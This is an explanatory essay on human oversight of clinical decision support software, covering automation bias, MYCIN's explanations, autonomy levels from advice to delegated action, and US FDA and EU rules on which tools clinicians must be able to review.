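# Human Oversight of Clinical Decision Support

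## What it means for a tool to suggest and a clinician to decide

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or advice for decisions about care. It ranges from simple reminders to complex risk prediction, and *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists alerting, critiquing and diagnosing among its uses. The software's suggestion for a particular patient may be one option, a ranked list, a risk score or an alert, but the clinician makes the decision. Human oversight is the clinician's role in this process, and it is meaningful when the clinician has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the outcome.

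Hospital doctors, for example, often start patients with infections on an extended-spectrum antibiotic, which covers resistant bacteria, although a standard drug would treat most of these patients safely. Four trials called INSPIRE, which randomised whole hospitals, tested a computer prompt meant to change this habit. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prompt works.

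Suppose a doctor admits a man with an abdominal infection and orders cefepime, a drug active against the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. Her order triggers software that uses his electronic record to estimate his risk of a *Pseudomonas* infection. The software uses a classification and regression tree, a model that sorts patients into risk groups by a series of splits. The developers built their models from data on 927,008 patients and considered more than 60 variables, including earlier antibiotics, past cultures with resistant organisms, other illnesses, admission blood results and how often the hospital's own cultures grow such organisms. If the man's estimated risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard-spectrum drug. Otherwise no prompt appears.

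The prompt is the suggestion, and its grounds are the man's data, the model that combined them, the 10% threshold, and whatever was missing from the record. According to the lead investigator's account in CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, the doctor sees a risk estimate for the specific antibiotic she has chosen. If the estimate is 4%, she knows the result of the calculation but not which facts lowered it, or whether the model had the one fact that worries her.

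The doctor then reviews the suggestion. Perhaps the patient has mentioned a resistant infection that a hospital abroad treated last winter. The trial hospitals let doctors override the prompt, meaning decide against its suggestion, for any reason. Her decision is the order she finally signs. The hospitals required an indication with every antibiotic order, so the chart shows what the drug was for, but the indication alone doesn't explain why she kept the cefepime despite the suggestion.

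Among the trials' 36,861 patients with cancer, Gohil and colleagues found that use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 17% to 27%, without evidence of more transfers to intensive care or longer stays. Doctors also received education and feedback on their own prescribing, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. The figures would also be the same whether each doctor had weighed the suggestion or simply accepted it.

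Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows advice that is wrong. For example, the doctor drops the cefepime because of the 4%, but the man does have a resistant infection. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the tool did not flag it. The INSPIRE prompt can lead to errors of omission because it appears only after someone orders an extended-spectrum drug. A doctor who orders a standard drug for a high-risk patient sees no prompt, and if she has come to take that as approval, she will not catch the mistake.

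When clinicians change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after AI support, the cause is not always automation bias. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after AI support and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinician's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases.

### The argument for visible grounds

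If the doctor gives up the cefepime, has she made a decision or has she complied? One argument holds that the answer depends on what she could see:

- To decide is to be able to reach a different conclusion for a reason.
- A bare answer gives the clinician nothing to weigh except her trust in the tool.
- So without grounds she can obey or refuse, but she cannot judge.

It follows that a clinician can decide on a suggestion only if they can see the reasons for it. US medical device law includes a version of this principle in its test of whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Both premises behind the conclusion are open to dispute.

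A doctor can arguably decide to follow a tool's suggestion without inspecting how the tool produced it. Doctors act every day on laboratory values whose derivation they never inspect, and nobody concludes that the laboratory made the decision. On this view, a doctor who knows that a tool was right for 95 of 100 similar patients has a good reason to follow it. Those who think that deciding requires inspecting the basis for a suggestion can answer that this reason is the same for all 100 patients, so it doesn't help her identify the five for whom the tool was wrong.

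The claim about bare answers seems too strong, because a clinician usually has her own view to compare with the tool's. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors received highly accurate risk levels without reasons and still misjudged about 29% of cases. Their comments suggested that they looked for an explanation when their own estimate differed from the tool's. They could weigh the disagreement but had no way to tell which estimate was right, and the study suggests that some may have fallen back on their own for that reason. Explanations existed only as a mock-up for a future version, so it is unclear whether they would have prevented these errors.

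Clinicians also do more with suggestions than obey or refuse them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found that the most common form of agreement was confirmation, in which the clinician already had a plan and the AI's output matched it. Clinicians less often adopted the AI's plan before forming their own. For one participant, a prediction that the patient would not need drugs to raise her blood pressure was one piece of evidence among others, and it made the participant more confident in trying fluids first.

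How much explanation a clinician needs may also depend on the decision. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when software allocates a bed than when she is trying to diagnose a pneumonia that could be something else. Two interviewees thought the need varied with the clinician's experience, and one, a senior nurse, said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do.

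Showing clinicians the grounds for a suggestion helps only if those grounds actually produced it, and only if clinicians who see them catch more of the tool's mistakes. The argument also assumes both conditions without stating them, but they are empirical claims that it cannot establish by itself.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

The people who built the early systems took seriously the need to give grounds for a suggestion. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules acquired from experts. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 for how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions definitely hold. The program reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that draw conclusions about identity, turned their conditions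 into new goals, and asked the doctor questions along the way. It recorded this process in a "history tree", which held each goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a session that shows the tree in use. When MYCIN asks its fifteenth question, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program displays its current goal, to find the organism's category, and the rule that makes the question relevant, Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence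 (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

Asking WHY a second time moves the explanation one level up the tree. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it, with a certainty of 0.9, to identify the organism.

HOW works in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. The doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, and it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. She asks the same about the gram stain and learns that she entered that result herself at question 11.

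So the chain ends in something the clinician can check. If she suspects that the laboratory misread the stain, she knows that Rule 037 no longer applies and that the case for Enterobacteriaceae loses its support. This gives her a reason to reach a different conclusion, which is the argument for making the grounds visible. The display was also a faithful explanation because it named the factors that actually produced the output. MYCIN's rules were built from a library of 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate the rules it had run into words.

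MYCIN's explanations could be faithful to its reasoning and still be insufficient. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, pointed out that its rules frequently left out the underlying cause. For example, the rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Only an expert could supply that fact. Users also had to call up every rule to follow the whole line of reasoning.

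The same paper lists four purposes of explanation: exposing errors while developers build the system, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. Persuasion fits poorly with oversight, because an explanation that can convince a doubtful doctor may convince her even when the advice is wrong. Shortliffe and Clancey's *Anticipating the Second Decade* is much closer to the argument above, describing the purpose of explanation as allowing the user to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Persuading users and letting them decide were both aims from the start, and the same display had to serve both.

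### What physicians asked for in 1980

MYCIN never entered routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a retrospective by the program's developers, attributes this largely to practical problems. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, in a consultation that could last 30 minutes or an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. The developers had been convinced that explanation was crucial to acceptance, but they admit they had relied on intuition, and in 1980 they set out to ask physicians.

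Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, collected questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated community physicians, a response rate of 41%. Nearly half of the 146 had no computing experience. Among other questions, they rated 15 statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, on a five-point scale that the researchers scored from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These were the six highest and three lowest averages:

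| Demand on a consultation system | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| Learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
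| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The highest- and lowest-ranked demands in the table are consistent with each other. Physicians who expect a system to be wrong sometimes can use its reasons, and they have cause to resist making its output the standard for everyone. The demands hardly differed between academics and private practitioners, or between physicians with and without computing experience. After the tutorial, the average demand rose from 0.44 to 0.72 and the order of importance stayed the same, but only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire.

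Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. This goes further than their data, because respondents only rated statements on paper and were not offered an accurate system that gave advice without explaining it. Nearly all of them were also academics or had an academic affiliation, so Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not generalise with certainty to physicians nationally. That caution is safer than the view in their recommendations, where they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a nationwide survey.

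More recent interviews support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained its rationale, especially when the suggestion was unfamiliar, while 16 insisted on a simple interface that works with existing records. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured clinicians' ability to spot a bad suggestion, which is different from their confidence in a recommendation.

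### The case against the "Greek oracle"

A different criticism came from the University of Pittsburgh, where a team had spent more than a decade on INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers, themselves included, had built on an over-ambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this helped explain why so few doctors had accepted such programs. In the oracle model, the physician brings a case, answers the program's questions, and otherwise defers to it. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed with them, objecting that the model wasted the physician's special skill as an observer and denied her adequate control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

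*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that one case took 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's condition into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings. The premise behind this effort was doubtful, since few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard.

This complaint is separate from the one about hidden grounds. MYCIN could display its rules on request, but it was still an oracle in the relevant sense because it controlled the dialogue. A doctor who knew a crucial fact the program had not considered could not volunteer it, and had to wait for the program to reach the right question. If Miller and Masarie are right, seeing the grounds may be necessary for a real decision, but it is not enough.

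Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge and used it in a set of tools that answered within seconds or a few minutes. A clinician could enter a few puzzling findings, such as fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure, and get back 135 ranked possibilities, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. She could also enter her own diagnosis and have the program criticise it. QMR then listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the expected findings she had not mentioned and might check next.

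In the second half of the antibiotic case, the doctor receives a recommendation and must find reasons for or against it. QMR's critique function reverses this order. The doctor commits to a judgment first, then receives a list of reasons and makes the final decision herself. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, calls the clinician the system's "pilot" and concludes that evaluations should compare how the clinician and the program perform together with what each achieves alone.

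## Settling whether a tool suggests or decides

Vendors sell very different products as "decision support", from tools that display a guideline to tools that write a prescription for a clinician to sign. To find out whether the clinician is still deciding, a hospital has to follow a suggestion from the screen to the patient and note who does what at each step.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for this, which they call a clinical autonomy gradient. It has five levels:

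- A0, informational support: the software supplies information.
- A1, advisory decision support: the software suggests what to do, and the clinician does it.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: the software prepares an action, such as an order, and a clinician must approve it for that patient before it goes ahead.
- A3, bounded delegated action: the software acts within set limits, and nobody approves the individual case at the time.
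- A4, adaptive autonomous management: the software manages care over time and adapts what it does.

Two of the steps between levels matter most. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, because at A2 the software prepares output that a computer system can carry out. A clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case before that output is released. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the software can act without that authorisation.

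A tool's level depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead it reaches and whether its scope can change, but these properties do not determine the level, so a very persuasive suggestion is still A1.

The scale applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. A program might advise on the choice of antibiotic (A1) and prepare the order for a follow-up blood test (A2). The same advice could be A1 in one hospital and A2 in another that has connected the software to its ordering system.

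The gradient is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different people would give the same tool the same level. Some cases look hard to classify, such as an alert with an "accept" button that rewrites the doctor's order. One committee member may see this as advice and another as a prepared action. A2 seems the better answer, because the software has already written the change and the button puts it into effect.

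Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 2 is advice that a clinician must approve, which is closer to A1 than to A2. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes a scheme in which tier 0 is work that physicians may not delegate. A vendor's claim that a product is "only level 2" is therefore uninformative unless the vendor names the scale and describes the workflow. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with clinical robots, recommends against a single autonomy label because it can hide who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

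### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's position. With a human in the loop, someone must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the software acts while someone supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can stop it in that particular case.

A2 has a human in the loop by definition, and at A0 and A1 the clinician carries out the action herself. At A3 the human can be on the loop or out of it. A pharmacist who sees each automatic order and can cancel it before the patient takes the drug is on the loop. If she only reads a monthly summary, she is out of the loop for every patient it covers, although she may still improve the system for later patients.

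Writers sometimes use these terms differently. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) proposes software that prepares low-risk work for a clinician to review. Zhai calls this supervision "human-on-the-loop", although it sounds like a human in the loop.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data and software, considers "human-in-the-loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* replace it with four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. The clinical loop covers its use with a patient, including who receives the output, how the software presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it. The governance loop determines which tools an institution deploys, who approves them and on what evidence. In the learning loop, people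 monitor the tool after deployment, manage its updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

AMIA argues that a clinician's check of the output is not enough, because clinicians have little computational training and limited information when they use the tool. Oversight works only if people with the relevant expertise have power at the right points, and the organisation must be accountable too. AMIA also wants consistent, enforceable federal rules, because it expects a patchwork of state laws to cause confusion.

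AMIA wants the most regulatory scrutiny for fully autonomous systems and describes tools mediated by clinicians as generally lower risk. But if a clinician's check is often inadequate, its presence alone is a weak reason to rate a tool as lower risk. AMIA can reply that it wants all four loops to work together. The lower rating then also depends on the other three loops, and a regulator who looks only for a clinician's signature won't have checked them.

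### The US exclusion for decision support

US law draws its own line. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a software function must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
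2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

All four concern the developer's intended purpose for the function. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The guidance represents the agency's current thinking and does not bind anyone.

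Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it takes in. A program that analyses a chest scan fails criterion 1, but one that uses the radiologist's written report of the scan can pass. Likewise, the waveform of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is a signal, while a clinician's note that the ECG shows atrial fibrillation is medical information.

Repeated measurements are harder to classify. FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information and the stream from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between them. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids can stay outside the device rules. But the agency regards repeated troponin results over 24 hours as a pattern, so software that uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack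 falls under the device rules.

Criterion 2 covers the kind of information that professionals exchange about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. FDA doesn't require that clinicians commonly discuss an item, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care.

These rules about data do not measure how much of the decision the software leaves to the clinician. A program that reads an image and offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses is a device. One that builds a similar list from symptoms and laboratory values may not be, although the clinician is equally free to reject either list. So a committee can't tell from a tool's device status whether it suggests or decides.

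Criterion 3 comes closer to that distinction. FDA accepts a list of options, a prioritised list, or a list of next steps to consider. For example, software may rank treatments for a patient with a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. A function fails the criterion if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive, or if the developer intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. An alarm for suspected sepsis fails for this reason. Recommendations to patients or caregivers also fail, because the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals.

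### When the software shows one option

Read strictly, criterion 3 gives developers an incentive to add poor alternatives. If only one treatment is suitable, software that shows only that treatment is a device, but software that also lists poor alternatives may not be. The longer list gives the clinician no real choice and could lead her to pick a worse treatment.

Under its current policy of enforcement discretion, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets all the criteria. The policy doesn't amend the Act's definition of a device, so the agency could change its approach without new legislation.

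The agency's examples set limits on data and urgency. Software may estimate a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but a prediction for the next 24 hours falls outside the policy. Software may recommend a single care pathway for chronic low back pain but not for acute back pain after trauma. It may also recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, as long as it doesn't analyse spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

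In the antibiotic example, symptoms and past treatment will often leave more than one reasonable drug, so someone must judge that only one is appropriate. For diagnoses, FDA's guidance refers to cases in which the alternatives are "highly improbable", but it offers no comparable test for drugs. If the developer builds the judgment that only one drug is appropriate into the software, the developer has made part of the decision before the doctor sees the recommendation. She can still refuse the drug, but unless the software shows which alternatives it ruled out and why, she may not notice that it ruled out the one she would have chosen.

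### Who checks a tool that is not a device

The FDA doesn't review a function as a device if it meets all four criteria, so the developer doesn't have to show the agency that it is safe and effective before a hospital uses it. Enforcement discretion has much the same practical effect for a tool that names one option. In both cases, safety depends more on the clinician's own review and any checks the hospital adds.

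This is logical because Congress excluded only functions whose basis a professional can review for herself. But the argument depends on that review taking place, and while the developer must make it possible, nobody has to show that it happens. If doctors have no time to review the basis, or can't judge it, there is no regulator to catch the error.

The contrast with regulated tools is smaller than it may seem, because some low-risk devices are also exempt from premarket review. The exclusion also covers reminders, drug-interaction warnings and order sets, and having the agency review every such product would cost a lot and improve safety little. FDA notes that the Health Secretary can, after notice and comment, return an excluded function to device status if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

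The European Union classifies decision-support software by the harm that decisions based on it could cause. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, device software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent "notified body" must assess the manufacturer's evidence or quality system. Rule 11 has no exception for software whose basis a clinician can review, so a ranked list of treatments that falls outside the US rules can still need outside assessment in Europe. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) interprets a separate law, the EU's AI Act, as requiring explicit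 physician oversight of these recommendations.

### One antibiotic tool, six versions

Suppose a doctor sees a stable adult with a urinary infection. The software uses only symptoms, diagnoses, allergies, earlier prescriptions and ordinary laboratory results from the record. Assume it shows the basis for its output well enough to meet criterion 4. The developer then gives it more and more to do.

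| What the software does | Level | Position under US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the guideline for urinary infections | A0 | Not a device |
| Ranks the suitable drugs for this patient | A1 | Not a device |
| Names one drug | A1 | Enforcement discretion if only one drug is clinically appropriate; otherwise a regulated device |
| Pre-fills the order for that drug and sends it once the doctor approves | A2 | Probably the same as naming one drug, but less certain |
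| Sends the order itself for patients who meet set conditions | A3 | A regulated device |
| Sends the order, then changes the drug as results arrive | A4 | A regulated device |

The software's legal classification and its level change at different points. When it names one drug instead of ranking several, its legal classification changes, but its level stays the same because the doctor still writes the order. When it pre-fills the order, it crosses the action-enablement boundary, though its legal classification may stay the same.

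The pre-filled order is the least certain entry because none of FDA's examples settles how to classify it. FDA accepts order sets from which a clinician chooses, and its examples of enforcement discretion include a draft treatment plan that a professional should review, revise and finalise. A pre-filled order resembles that draft, but a completed order for a single drug could look like a treatment directive, especially if the doctor needs only one click to send it.

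A tool moves more clearly from suggesting to deciding when it sends the order itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. Software that sends the prescription replaces the doctor's judgment in that case, so it fails criterion 3. The doctor also can't review the basis for the prescription before it goes out.

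Small changes to the facts can also alter the legal answer, even when the software produces the same list. If the patient may have sepsis, even the ranked list becomes a device function, because the FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets criterion 4. The list is also a device function if the software gives it to the patient instead of the doctor.

State law may add another classification. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation on 24 November 2026 that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision, which would cover the versions up to A2. A "directive" system acts under an approved written protocol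 before a provider reviews the action. In the FDA's guidance, "directive" instead describes an output specifying what the clinician should do.

### The FDA's 2026 consultation

The FDA has also asked whether it should assess some tools by how far they act. On 18 August 2026 it opened a consultation on devices that use generative AI (systems, such as large language models, that produce new text or other content). *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, and the agency stresses that it is not draft or final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October.

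*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes placing each function on two axes. The first is the activity, which ranges from non-directive information to action-directing information, then action under a professional's supervision, and finally full autonomy. The second is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output.

Unlike the autonomy gradient, the activity axis separates mild advice from strong advice. In the FDA examples reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, and advice on adjusting a patient's basal insulin ranks as high risk even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The agency would judge directiveness by substance, so adding "talk to your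 doctor" would not make an output less directive.

The consultation also covers testing, for which the FDA is considering a competency-based approach modelled on how clinicians are trained and licensed. Developers would first run standard tests on the finished device, then confirm its performance in more realistic clinical conditions. Lenz notes that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians using a new device would then rely more on their own checks at first.

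Critics have focused on the boundaries between categories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that the line between non-directive and action-directing is not self-evident. The Chamber, a business federation, wants positive criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp category lines would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks, and the padded treatment list would be an example of this under criterion 3. It also wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, which is reasonable only if the regulator can tell a real review from a nominal one.

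*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't help developers work out whether a function is a device at all. The Cures Act criteria therefore still determine which tools the new framework would reach. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

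### How advice turns into a decision

A tool can keep its official classification while the clinician's part in the decision shrinks. Defaults are one cause. Suppose the antibiotic software pre-fills the order and sends it after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels. Nobody has authorised the order for this patient, so the tool is at A3, even if the vendor describes the doctor as having the final say. A committee can detect this by asking whether the patient would get the drug if the clinician did nothing, in which case the software is making the decision.

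Batch approval is less obvious. A doctor who selects twenty pre-filled orders and signs them together has formally authorised each one. But Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be informed and specific to the case, and a single signature on twenty unread orders meets neither condition. Utah's draft has a similar test. Nonalgorithmic reports that it counts a review as meaningful when a licensed clinician has assessed the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it.

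Clinicians are more likely to sign off on a recommendation without reading it when they are short of time. FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks time to consider other information. The same reasoning applies to a routine clinic with a long queue, although the agency's exclusion of time-critical decisions doesn't cover it. The developer may have designed the software for a clinician with time to read its output, but the hospital sets the number of patients per hour.

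Having to justify an override adds to this. Suppose accepting a suggestion takes two seconds and overriding it takes a minute, because the doctor must type a reason. If she sees thirty suggestions in a shift and doubts six of them, overriding those six takes six minutes, while accepting them takes twelve seconds. She may reasonably override only the one or two that worry her most, in which case the tool decides the others.

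Shared CAIRE, a UK research project, found that clinicians and patient participants were both concerned about what happens when an AI tool and a clinician disagree, and all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A doctor who expects this may find it safer to agree with the tool, since a typed override takes time and also leaves a record that she rejected advice that could turn out to be right.

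Some overrides should still take effort. Ignoring a severe allergy warning can kill a patient, and requiring a reason may stop a careless click. The INSPIRE hospitals, by contrast, let doctors override the antibiotic prompt for any reason, which suits a suggestion to use a narrower drug when the doctor may know something that isn't in the record. Hospitals can also make accepting a suggestion take more effort. Zhai recommends deliberate "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions, so that a clinician must stop and think before a dangerous action goes ahead.

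Some researchers would respond to weak review by openly delegating some decisions to the AI. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that the AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians in the rest. They expect better overall performance and possibly less reviewing time. Their proposal is more honest than requiring a signature that nobody takes seriously, and it could free clinicians to concentrate on the cases that need them. But it relies heavily on the delegation criteria, because if a patient is wrongly classed as simple, no clinician reviews the case and could catch the error.

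Delegation also requires stronger evidence than advice does. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports the American Medical Association's position that agentic AI, software that can plan and carry out tasks, must earn clinical authority through evidence. Liu and Liu add that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. If a hospital finds its doctors signing pre-filled orders without reading them, it can fix the review process, or it can treat the tool as A3 and require that stronger evidence. If it does neither, it has delegated the decision on evidence it accepted only for advice.

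## Specifying what the clinician must be able to see

A tool that leaves the decision to the clinician has to give her something to review besides the suggestion. A requirement to "show the grounds" is too vague for a developer to build from or a hospital to put in a contract, because a list of variables, a link to a guideline or a long validation report could each satisfy it. The fourth criterion of the US exclusion, on independent review of the basis for a recommendation, is a more precise starting point.

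### The fourth criterion, item by item

Congress left the details open, and FDA fills them in with four recommendations. A developer may take another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's advice.

1. **Intended use and user.** The developer states what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. A doctor can then see that a dosing tool for adults doesn't cover the 15-year-old in front of her.
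2. **Required inputs.** The developer lists the medical information the tool needs and explains in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For a dosing tool, this could include whether staff must weigh the patient or may estimate.
3. **Method, data and validation.** The developer explains in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm. This covers the general approach (an expert panel, for example, or machine learning), the data, and the results of validation studies. The professional should be able to judge whether the data represent her own patients, whether the developer kept its development and validation data separate, and for which groups the tool's performance is untested or highly variable.
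4. **This patient.** The output shows the relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The first three items can be in the software or its labelling, which includes the manual, but the fourth has to be in the output. A warning in the manual that missing data make results less reliable would not be enough, because the doctor needs to know whether a value is missing for the patient she is treating.

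FDA expects developers to explain the basis for their software's recommendations, even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the agency has relaxed its expectations for describing the method. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Polsinelli, explains that the 2022 guidance recommended describing the algorithm's "logic or methods". In the 2026 version, FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods. This change helps developers of large machine-learning models, whose logic nobody can write out in plain language.

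FDA did not relax the fourth item to match. The guidance still says that a professional will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching his data to guideline criteria. A developer can therefore describe a model in general terms but still has to account for each recommendation, and that account may not be accurate. When the model is opaque, accounting for each recommendation is harder than describing the model.

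### Examples that pass and fail

One of FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines to the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the patient's record. It meets criterion 4 because it names the guidelines, describes how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor who disagrees can find the point of disagreement, such as a laboratory result she knows is out of date.

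A second tool suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling states its purpose, users and patient population. It still fails, for three reasons:

- The doctor can't tell what information the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- She has no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, including how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.
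- She can't see the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

The size of the training set doesn't make up for any of these. A doctor whose patient has very dense breasts needs to know how many of the 100,000 women also had very dense breasts, and how well the tool worked for those women.

Two other examples are very similar tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool passes because it explains how the developer selected the studies, identifies the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including its size and whether it was randomised. It also shows the basis of the ranking, the studies that most closely match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels. The depression tool shows which patient information it uses, but it fails because it doesn't provide the full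 study reports or identify the closest-matching studies and other considerations such as the label warnings.

The two tools could use the same ranking method and still differ under criterion 4 because of what they display. Of the missing items, the closest-matching studies are probably the most useful during an appointment. If the patient is 80 and the best match is a trial in people under 65, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the ranking. She is unlikely to read a full report while the patient waits, but nobody can check the tool's summary without one.

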